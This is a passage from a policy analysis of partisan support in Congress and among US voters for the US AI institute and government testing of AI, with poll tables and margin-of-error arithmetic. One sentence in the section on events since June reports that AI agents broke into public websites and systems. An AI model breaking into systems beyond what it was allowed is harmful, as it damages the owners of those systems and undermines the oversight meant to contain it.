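| Participation by American developers | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Power to punish developers | None | Fines |
| Money for the US institute | Up to $20 million a year | None |

If the Energy Department became the government's main tester, appropriators might see less reason to expand a voluntary programme at NIST. Support for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill is therefore evidence that a senator wants government testing, but not that they want more money for the US institute.

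The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. They wrote in their letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Supporters of the US institute could agree and still prefer to leave the testing with NIST.

### What has happened since June

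AIP lists no action on the AI Security and Innovation Act after the committee's vote. The House and Senate would both have to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Several bipartisan efforts followed in the House within a week. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus on small AI businesses and planned for it to start work on a federal framework.

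Republican leaders did not share the sense of urgency. Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and indicated that the House would not act on AI before recessing until after the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Neither man was speaking about the institute, and the administration had requested more money for it. But their reluctance to regulate AI also delayed bills that do not regulate anyone, because the leaders decide which bills reach the floor.

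The Senate is a further obstacle, since most bills need 60 votes there and Republicans usually cannot pass one alone. Cruz's committee would normally handle legislation on NIST. His objections in 2024 concerned an order that Trump has since revoked and an administration that has left office, so they are a poor guide to whether he would accept the institute now.

### How much each kind of record can prove

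A member's action reveals an opinion of the institute only if a supporter and an opponent would have acted differently. Sponsoring a bill is good evidence of support because it is voluntary, but it identifies only the strongest supporters. Nine of the 100 senators sponsored the Senate bill in 2024, and eight of the 435 representatives had sponsored the House bill of 2026. The others may have been opposed or indifferent, or nobody may have asked them to sponsor.

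Committee votes include members who did not volunteer a position. The House committee vote of June 2026 is the best evidence among them, because it was a recorded vote on a bill devoted to the institute. The two voice votes of 2024 are weaker evidence of agreement, because they show only that opponents did not insist on a count. None of the three votes shows how much money members would accept. Neither party has had to vote on a larger budget in committee, because Stevens and Obernolte both withdrew their amendments.

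Members' statements can show preferences that their votes don't. Babin, the chairman, and Lofgren both voted for a ceiling of $20 million, and it is clear only from Babin's remarks that he wanted more than $100 million. But stating a preference requires little of a member. Babin has not had to commit to taking the money from anything else, as an appropriator would.

Votes on large spending packages provide almost no evidence of how members view the institute, because the packages pay for so much else. One cannot infer that Democrats oppose the institute from the party-line committee vote on the House's FY2027 bill, or that Republicans support it from the lopsided votes for the FY2026 package. A recorded vote on an amendment that changed only the institute's funding would be far better evidence.

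### Divisions within each party

Republicans who support the institute usually describe it as a way to compete with China or protect the country. Babin linked the 2026 bill to Trump's AI Action Plan and to the Chinese Communist Party's investment in AI. Part of the institute's appeal to these members is that it has no power over companies. In 2024 Lucas praised his committee's nine AI bills, including the one on the institute, because they did not "impose regulations and burdensome requirements".

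In 2024, Cruz saw the same voluntary body as the start of a regulatory system. Hawley has the opposite complaint, because he wants evaluations that companies cannot refuse. Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have made AI legislation a low priority, while a Republican chairman wants a budget several times larger than the president requested. Republicans have also changed their position on money. Lucas thought $10 million was plenty in 2024, but less than two years later Obernolte, who had sponsored the $10 million bill, proposed ten times as much. By then, the models had become far more capable and a Republican president controlled the institute.

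Democrats have disagreed more about what they would accept to secure the institute than about whether it should exist. Trahan, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California backed a draft that would suspend some state laws for three years, and other Democrats attacked it for that reason. Lofgren cosponsored the 2024 bill although she thought its budget was much too small, while Stevens tried to change it before giving way.

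Democrats also differ from Republicans, and sometimes from each other, on what the institute should study. House Democratic staff said in 2024 that the greatest differences between the House and Senate bills concerned AI safety and misuse. In 2026 Foushee proposed that the institute assess risks to children, then withdrew the amendment. Blumenthal wants a compulsory programme in another department. Lofgren objected when the House bill dropped "safety" from the institute's name, but in 2026 she supported a bill that used "security" instead. After the vote she thanked colleagues in both parties and promised to keep fighting for Democratic priorities on AI (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026).

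## How do Democratic and Republican voters divide?

Most Democratic and most Republican voters say they favour government testing of advanced AI. Support is higher among Democrats in some polls and among Republicans in others. In January 2025, Democrats were 15 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support writing the US institute into law. In June 2026 the gap was one point, but the pollster had changed the wording of the question. No pollster appears to have published results on how much money voters think the institute should get.

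### The poll of January 2025

From 19 to 21 January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,228 people about the US institute by name, and 56% supported authorizing it through legislation. AIPI, a nonprofit that according to TIME advocates more caution about AI, ran the poll for the news site Transformer, which published the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. Trump returned to office on the second day of polling, and the institute still had "safety" in its name.

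AIPI described the institute to respondents in flattering terms close to its official mission statement, as a body that would maximize AI's benefits and reduce harm to national security, public safety and individual rights. It told them that a law would make the institute stable whoever was president, and gave no arguments against the idea.

The poll also asked about two related proposals. One was a bill that would authorize the institute, set up testing facilities at government laboratories, offer prizes for AI breakthroughs and promote international work on standards. It resembled the Senate bill that had lapsed earlier that month. The other was a privately funded foundation for NIST, like the one in the EPIC Act. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* gives the full results:

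| Proposal | Party | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize the institute | Democrats | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| | Republicans | 48% | 14% | 38% |
| Pass the wider bill | Democrats | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| | Republicans | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Create a foundation for NIST | Democrats | 48% | 18% | 35% |
| | Republicans | 40% | 19% | 41% |

The party gap, meaning Democratic support minus Republican support, was 15 points on authorization, 10 on the bill and 8 on the foundation.

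Voters in both parties were less likely to support the bill than authorization alone, even though the bill included authorization. Some respondents may have disliked the bill's other provisions, and others may have been less willing to judge a longer list.

The foundation question came closest to addressing funding, since AIPI told respondents that NIST was "strapped for federal funding". Even after that prompt, less than half of either party supported the foundation. But respondents could have opposed it because they thought Congress should fund NIST properly or because they thought NIST should manage with less, and their answers do not show which.

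### Opposition or uncertainty?

In this poll, Republicans were 15 points less likely than Democrats to support authorizing the institute, mostly because more of them were unsure. They were 12 points more likely to be unsure and 3 points more likely to oppose authorization.

Leaving out unsure respondents narrows the gap in support between the parties from 15 points to 8. Among those with a view, about 85% of Democrats (63 out of every 74) and about 77% of Republicans (48 out of every 62) supported authorization.

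This calculation assumes that unsure voters would eventually divide like everyone else in their party, which they might not. If every unsure Republican had decided against the institute, a narrow majority of the party would have opposed it. In January 2025, however, the institute was little more than a year old, and few people outside the field had reason to know of it. Unsure Republicans outnumbered Republican opponents by nearly three to one, so a Republican member of Congress who voted for the institute would have faced little organized support or opposition from the party's voters.

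### The margin of error on a party gap

The margin of error on a gap between two groups is larger than the margin on either group's result, because chance affects who ends up in both groups. AIPI's published results do not give the number of Democrats and Republicans, so suppose that there were 400 of each. The usual 95% margin on the authorization gap would be

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 400 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 400) ≈ 0.068

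or about 7 percentage points. The true gap would then probably lie somewhere between 8 and 22 points.

That range is too narrow because the formula assumes a simple random sample. AIPI weighted its results, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matched the population on education, age, gender, race and past vote. Weighting makes the results less precise. AIPI reported a margin of error of 3.5 points for all 1,228 respondents, a quarter more than the 2.8 points for a simple random sample of that size. If the margin on the party gap is also a quarter larger, it is about 8.5 points, and the probable range is 6.5 to 23.5 points.

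The gap on authorization is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The 8-point gap on the NIST foundation could be due to chance, because it is no larger than its margin of error.

By the same arithmetic, the authorization gap's 12-point difference in uncertainty has a margin of error of about 8 points, and its 3-point difference in opposition has a margin of about 6. The poll is therefore good evidence that Republicans were less sure about the institute than Democrats were, but not that they were more opposed to it.

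None of these margins accounts for how AIPI found its respondents. It used web panels, whose members usually sign up to answer surveys. If people who sign up differ from other Americans in ways that weighting does not correct, a larger sample would not remove the resulting bias.

### The same question in June 2026

AIPI asked about authorizing the institute again on 10 and 11 June 2026, this time in a survey of 1,007 likely voters. It was about a week after Trump signed his order on testing AI models and two weeks before the House Science Committee approved its bill 29 to 0. The party gap had almost vanished, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

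| | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in favour | 63% | 67% |
| Republicans in favour | 48% | 66% |
| Democrats unsure | 26% | 15% |
| Republicans unsure | 38% | 16% |
| Democrats in favour, among those with a view | 85% | 79% |
| Republicans in favour, among those with a view | 77% | 79% |

Republicans with an opinion were about as favourable to the institute in 2025 as in 2026, but far more Republicans had an opinion in 2026. The last two rows therefore don't clearly show that Republicans changed their minds in its favour. Democrats with an opinion became slightly less favourable. Support among independents was 57% in both polls.

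AIPI also reworded the question between the polls. In 2025 it described an "AI Safety Institute" that created voluntary standards. In 2026 it described an office that evaluated American and foreign AI systems for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, a description that may appeal more to Republicans. It also added supporters' argument that a law would help the country lead on global standards, and opponents' warning about bureaucracy and too much government influence over the industry. The opposing argument could explain why opposition among Democrats rose from 11% to 18%.

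The samples also differed. Likely voters probably follow politics more closely than the general public, so fewer of them would be unsure on any question.

The gap between the parties fell by 14 points, but this change would be hard to measure precisely even if both polls had used identical questions and samples. The margin of error on the change is about 13 points after allowing for weighting in both polls, because it combines the uncertainty of four separate percentages. The parties probably did move closer together, but the gap could have narrowed by anywhere from about 1 point to about 27.

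### Are the party differences negligible?

AIPI published its own account of the June survey in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). One section is titled "Partisan differences are negligible", and the text puts the widest party gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls. The full results contradict this. Several questions produced wider gaps, including one on the formal review of AI models:

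| Question in the June 2026 survey | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| Support a formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Support a bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Support authorizing the institute | 67% | 66% | +1 |
| Prefer required review to voluntary review | 70% | 62% | +8 |
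| Prefer a formal safety review to light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 |
| Prefer a focus on safety review to a focus on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | +12 |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | 73% | 56% | +17 |

The survey had two questions about formal review, but AIPI's report gives party figures for only one. That question described an executive order White House officials were considering and asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review. Republicans were 2 points more favourable than Democrats. The question with the 12-point gap compared the review to the approval of new drugs and offered an alternative in which companies would mostly test their own models and the government would step in after problems occurred.

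With about 350 people in each group, a 12-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 9 points after weighting, so it is probably real. The 9-point Republican lead on national security testing is slightly smaller than its margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance.

AIPI also claimed in a chart heading that more than 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested. But in its own figures, 61% of Republicans supported government-led safety standards, and 62% preferred required review to voluntary review.

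The report's broader claim is better supported. On every question in the table, majorities of both parties chose the option with more oversight. The survey is good evidence that most Republicans support testing, with the usual caution about web panels. How closely the parties agree varies by question.

The party divide in AIPI's polling depended on the format of the question. Republicans were about as favourable as Democrats, or more so, when asked to support or oppose a single proposal on testing or the institute, but Democrats were more likely to choose government review when the alternative was leaving more to the companies. These results are compatible, because a Republican can accept a specific government test and still find a lighter approach appealing.

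The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a reprinted USA Today story, reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support a formal review. It did not mention that respondents had been choosing between two approaches, or that the same survey had asked directly about support for a review and found slightly higher support among Republicans.

### Other polls on testing and a federal agency

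Several other organizations published results by party in 2025 and 2026. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, asked about government tests in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and added a question on a new federal agency in *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). YouGov did the fieldwork for *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children. Verasight, a polling company, paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

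| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 30 July to 7 August 2025 | 1,202 adults | Government test for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| Program for Public Consultation, 11 to 26 February 2026 | 2,509 adults | The same kind of test | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| Program for Public Consultation, 11 to 26 February 2026 | 2,509 adults | New federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% | +6 |
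| Institute for Family Studies, 7 May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | White House proposal to vet AI systems | 79% of Harris voters | 90% of Trump voters | −11 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 8 to 10 May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Plan by Trump for government tests before release | Not asked | 77% | n/a |
| Verasight, 18 to 19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 91% | 87% | +4 |
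| Verasight, 18 to 19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Government power to block a risky system | 83% | 80% | +3 |

The Maryland researchers did the most to get people to think about the question before answering. In 2025 they gave respondents a briefing and the best arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had reviewed. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. Support for a government test was 79%, close to the 81% the group had found in March 2024. People who still support a proposal after hearing a good case against it are less likely to change their minds when a politician makes that case.

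But the test in those surveys differed from the kind the US institute runs. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. The government would check them for bias, security flaws and violations of regulations before anyone could use them. People could want that protection without caring whether a frontier model can break into a company's network. The survey also compared the approach to the compulsory testing of new drugs.

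The agency in the 2026 survey resembles the institute more closely. It would monitor new AI programs, try to anticipate problems and define best practices, but it would also "enforce regulation", which the institute cannot do. The 79% support among Republicans is notable because a new regulator should be harder for them to accept than a voluntary testing body.

The researchers put the same questions to 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts between 27 May and 25 June 2026. Across these states and districts, support for the agency ranged from 66% to 85% among Republicans and from 76% to 89% among Democrats. The researchers had picked the questions because earlier surveys had found agreement on them, so the series cannot show how often the parties agree on AI or anything else.

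Independent review had the highest overall support of the proposals in the table, at 89% of adults, probably in part because of how Verasight asked the question. Respondents could strongly support, support, oppose or strongly oppose each proposal, and the published results show no "not sure" option. On other questions in the survey that offered one, between 33% and 56% of respondents chose it, so some supporters of independent review would probably have done the same. Independent review means review by third parties, so the result does not show support for testing by the government.

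When nearly everyone supports a proposal, the parties can't differ much. Support for independent review was 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans, a gap of only 4 points. But Republicans were nearly one and a half times as likely as Democrats to oppose it (13% versus 9%).

### How a president's name affects the answers

As the Institute for Family Studies had expected, Harris voters were less supportive than Trump voters of the Trump White House's proposal to vet AI systems, but few opposed it. About 5% of Harris voters and 3% of Trump voters were against it, and most of the 11-point gap in support came from Harris voters who were neutral. Voters who lacked a reason to trust the proposal tended to withhold judgement rather than reject it, as Republicans did with the US institute in January 2025.

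Democratic and Republican voters gave about equal support when pollsters asked, without mentioning the White House, whether AI systems should be evaluated for national security and for the well-being of families. This suggests that the White House label created the gap, but the question changed in other ways too. A better design would ask half the sample about "a White House proposal" and the other half about "a proposal", with every other word the same.

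Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also named the president in its poll. It told its Republican respondents that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before release, and 77% supported it. ARI did not ask a version of the question without Trump's name or poll any Democrats, so it is unclear how much of that support was for the plan itself. In a separate question that did not mention Trump, 71% of the same respondents wanted the law to require independent security tests for the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred to let companies test their own.

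### Sponsors and leading wording

Most of these polls come from organizations with an interest in the result. For example, the AI Policy Institute states in *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* that its "core mission" is to show that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. A poll in which voters did not care would undercut that mission.

ARI has a more direct stake. The week it released its poll of Republicans, it sent the White House a letter recommending mandatory testing of frontier models and a permanent enforcement structure in the Commerce Department, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. It has also lobbied on the budget, helping lead an April 2024 letter in which more than 80 organizations, companies and universities asked Congress to fully fund NIST's request for AI work (Federation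 of American Scientists, 2024).

An interested sponsor can still run an honest poll, and AIPI and ARI both published their questions, so outsiders can check them. Some of the questions are poor. ARI asked Republicans whether they agreed with David Sacks, who had said that "we've got to let the private sector cook", or with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said that the administration would "make sure that things stay safe". They chose Bessent by 71% to 12%, but few people oppose safety, and neither quotation mentions a test, a law or an agency.

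ARI also asked people to choose between a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, and "neither". The question did not offer voluntary testing, the current US system, so it is unsurprising that 91% picked one of the two compulsory schemes.

In AIPI's June survey, 84% of respondents overall agreed with the statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. The statement combines a claim about the risk with a call for action, so someone who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, whatever the subject.

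AIPI defends its methods by pointing out that in 2023 it had YouGov repeat a set of its questions and got closely matching results. This is reassuring about AIPI's panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so the comparison could not show whether any questions were leading.

Leading wording distorts the level of support more than the party gap. If a question's phrasing adds 10 points to support in both parties, the gap stays the same. The gap changes only when the phrasing sways one party more than the other, as a president's name does, or when support is too close to 100% to rise further. So the polls' party gaps are somewhat more trustworthy than their headline percentages, unless the question contains a partisan cue.

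Polls without an advocacy sponsor also find a worried public. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). But the parties can be far apart on regulation in general. In a survey of a randomly recruited panel, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026).

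### Support for testing is not support for a budget

Nobody appears to have asked voters in a published poll whether the US institute should receive $10 million, $27 million or $84 million, or what the government should give up to pay for it. The polls on testing don't answer these questions, because respondents could support a test without expecting it to cost them anything, or could want the developers to pay.

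In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported government testing for national security risks. If, to use invented figures, a fifth of those Democrats and two fifths of those Republicans wanted AI companies to bear the whole cost, support for taxpayer-funded testing would be 45% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. Neither party would then have a majority for a budget, and Republicans would be less likely than Democrats to support one despite being more likely to support testing.

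One AI poll did name a sum, though not for the AI Safety Institute. In June 2024, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, and Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, asked 1,225 likely voters about spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money on AI research and development. About three in five opposed it, including 54% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, according to Fairclough in *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn’t Fund AI Innovation*. Opposition rose by 8 points after the pollsters told respondents about lobbying by AI companies.

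That result suggests that voters who are concerned about AI don't necessarily support spending on it. It is weak evidence about support for the institute, because the money was meant to advance AI rather than check it, and the sum was about 3,200 times the institute's yearly limit. In the same poll, 73% said Congress should not fund AI innovation until it had passed consumer protection laws, so many of the opponents may have wanted more oversight.

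*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, also suggests that voters may divide more by party over housing proposals with a stated price. Nationally, 86% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favoured investing $40 billion in apartments and similar homes for people on low incomes, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 21 points on a $25 billion programme for local governments and 15 points on $24 billion in rent vouchers. On two proposals without a price, the gap was 8 points for tax incentives for builders and 5 points for a ban on large corporations owning single-family homes.

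If the same thing happened with AI, a question that included the institute's budget would divide the parties more than the polls on testing do. But the proposals with a price were also the ones that had the government spend directly on poorer households, which the parties have long disagreed about. Each sum was also at least 2,400 times the institute's limit, and voters who object to spending $24 billion may not object to spending $27 million.

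Gallup has asked about trading speed of development, rather than money, for AI safety. In its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technological rivalry with other countries, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans held this view. Gallup did not specify which rules it meant.

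The same survey asked who should test AI systems before release, which bears more directly on the institute. Independent experts were the most popular choice, at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and each company at 37%. Respondents could evidently choose more than one. Congress could pay independent experts, so preferring them does not necessarily mean opposing a budget.

A pollster could measure support for the institute's funding by telling respondents that the government now spends up to $10 million a year on testing advanced AI through the institute, then asking whether Congress should lower that figure, keep it or raise it to $27 million. The pollster would also tell a random half of the sample that the increase might come out of NIST's other research. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the support remains when respondents know about the possible trade-off. The pollster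 would have to choose the units carefully, since the same increase can be described as "$17 million more of taxpayers' money" or "5 cents more per American".

Measuring the party gap precisely would require a larger sample than most existing polls have. AIPI's June 2026 survey, for example, had about 340 Republicans. If about 60% of each party is in favour, a pollster needs roughly 740 Democrats and 740 Republicans in a simple random sample to measure the gap to within 5 points, or about 1,150 of each with weighting like AIPI's in 2025. Splitting the sample in two to test the trade-off would double those numbers.

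## Why does the party divide change from one question to another?

In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll from April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Ten months later, 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in a Vanderbilt University poll favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*). The questions differed, so the apparent Republican lead in the second poll may not reflect a change in opinion.

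### Two polls and two questions

The Massachusetts question was about "strict" government regulation. Vanderbilt's may not have been specifically about AI. Axios describes the result as support for regulating technology companies, and the university's announcement, reprinted in Daily Record's *VU Unity Poll* (2026), calls it support for "technology regulation". Support among Democrats was 10 points lower in Vanderbilt's poll than in the Massachusetts one, whereas a milder version of the same question should have raised support in both parties.

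Chance may also have played a part. Vanderbilt surveyed 1,032 adults. If about 400 of them belonged to each party, the margin of error on the 5-point Republican lead would be about 7 points even before weighting, so there may have been no real difference between the parties. The 17-point difference between the two polls' party gaps is harder to explain by chance, because its margin of error would be about 12 points after weighting if the Massachusetts poll included about as many people from each party as Vanderbilt's did.

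Other polls on AI regulation in general vary even more. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew Research Center's figures on trust in the United States to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done enough, first in spring 2026 (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026) and again that summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table also includes the Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall and the Fox News poll reported by Balara.

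| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly (Massachusetts) | April 2025 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 2025 | 88% | 79% | +9 |
| Favour regulation (Vanderbilt) | February 2026 | 56% | 61% | −5 |
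| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February to March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| Put protecting the public before promoting innovation (Fox News) | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | June to July 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 |

The Vanderbilt poll and the first Annenberg survey are the most useful pair to compare. The same company, SSRS, conducted the interviews for both in late February 2026, yet one found a Republican lead of 5 points and the other a Democratic lead of 24. Opinion could not have changed that much in a few days, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

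Five explanations might account for the pattern:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which party holds the White House | Voters trust the government more, and want less change, when their own party governs | Repeated polls, and an experiment on another subject |
| "Safety" or "security" wording | Democrats respond more to "safety", Republicans to "security" | Comparisons of different questions; no direct experiment |
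| General views on regulation and federal spending | Democrats lead, especially on compulsory rules and large budgets | Correlation |
| Trust in AI companies | The party that trusts the companies less wants more outside testing | Correlation |
| Low familiarity | The less informed party is less sure, and opinions change easily | Correlation |

### Which party holds the White House

Voters tend to be satisfied with the government when they like the president, which can produce party gaps in either direction. Imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans under a Republican president. In each party, 80 people judge AI policy on its merits and split evenly on every question, while the other 20 answer out of party loyalty. If a pollster asks whether the government has done too little about AI, 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans say yes. If the question is whether they trust the government to regulate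 AI, 40 Democrats and 60 Republicans say yes. The party gap (Democrats minus Republicans) is +20 on the first question and −20 on the second, although the two parties hold the same views about AI.

The real answers under President Trump look much like this. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too much. The parties differed because more Republicans (31%) than Democrats (12%) thought it had done about the right amount.

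Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) provides a better test because it compares answers to the same question under Biden and Trump. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Pew interviewed 5,119 adults in the second survey, and the reversal is far too large to be due to chance.

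Party differences in trust seem to depend on who would do the regulating. Anderson and Bishop found that Republicans did not trust every regulator more than Democrats did. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

Average Republican support for AI development has been higher than Democratic support since December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and had 8,551 respondents by the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, overall average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates to 0.46 in the last 30.

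The timing fits the White House explanation if voters were looking ahead to the change of government. But Jones can only speculate about the cause, and also suggests that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats. The respondents came from a paid online platform and were not a perfectly representative sample. People can also support AI development and still want the government to test AI.

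The only experiment that bears directly on this explanation was about spraying citrus crops with antibiotics, which the Environmental Protection Agency had approved under both Trump and Biden. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) could therefore give 5,566 people the same scientific arguments while randomly varying which administration they named. People were less likely to support the spraying if the researchers named the other party's administration. This is good evidence that a president's party can affect support for a regulator's technical decision. The 11-point gap in favour of the Trump White House's plan to vet AI systems suggests that the same is true of AI testing.

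Some attitudes changed too early for Trump's return to be the cause. According to Anderson and Bishop, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president. It then rose more slowly, to 51% in June 2025. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

### "Safety" and "security"

Polls give little sign that Republican voters dislike the word "safety", although the Trump administration removed it from the US institute's name in 2025. In the AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026, Republicans were 9 points more likely than Democrats to support government testing for "national security" risks, which is consistent with such a dislike, but they were also 2 points more likely to support a "formal safety review". Gallup's question mentioned both "AI safety" and "data security", so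 the effects of the two words cannot be separated.

No pollster appears to have published an experiment that changed only "safety" to "security". *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a different change in wording on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, describing AI's effects on the environment positively to some people and negatively to others, at random. The positive description reduced support for regulation. Wording can therefore influence opinion on AI, but the experiment is not evidence that these two words divide the parties.

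Foreign competition seems to matter more than word choice. In a September 2026 Politico poll, many Americans, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over China and other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In the Fox News poll, the parties were only 6 points apart on putting protecting the public before innovation, but about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Gallup found a similar divide, with 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans preferring to develop AI with a broad group of allies.

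Rivalry with China does not necessarily turn Republicans against AI regulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that Republicans opposed regulation more than other voters did, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it when the pollster warned that China might take the lead.

Concern about China may even increase support for a government tester. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research organization. The researchers asked people whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The choices included the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and "none of the above".

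The researchers then estimated how other attitudes were related to these choices. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale, multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 1.14 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.135). A nine-point difference multiplied them by about 3.4. More concerned people were also more likely to choose private firms, but concern had no clear effect on support for either kind of partnership.

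This might explain why Republicans respond well to descriptions of the institute that mention foreign AI systems. But the analysis did not include party, and operating an AI system is a different job from testing one. The argument also depends on a separate survey to show that Republicans are more concerned about China, and both steps rest on correlation.

### General views on regulation and spending

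Democrats are usually more favourable to regulation than Republicans, but the parties were much closer on AI in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for a progressive advocacy group. The pollster asked which of two worries about regulating business was greater, and asked a similar question about AI. On business in general, 27% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans chose the same answer, a difference of 34 points. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer, a difference of 9 points.

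The Massachusetts poll offers some support for this explanation. Eichen and colleagues found that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation after controlling for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. They took this as further evidence that the parties agree. But most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The result is equally consistent with a real 12-point gap that exists because conservatives are warier of regulation.

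General attitudes would also explain why Democrats lead when a pollster offers a lighter alternative to government review, as the AI Policy Institute did. They do not explain the Vanderbilt result, or why so few Republicans in the Annenberg surveys thought the government had gone too far. Republicans also do not seem to want the states to regulate AI instead. When Annenberg asked in spring 2026 who should take the lead, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government, and 15% of each party chose the states. The remaining Republicans were mostly unsure.

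Attitudes to federal spending remain untested for the institute, because no published poll has asked about its budget.

### Trust in AI companies

The parties used to have similar opinions of AI companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figure had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats.

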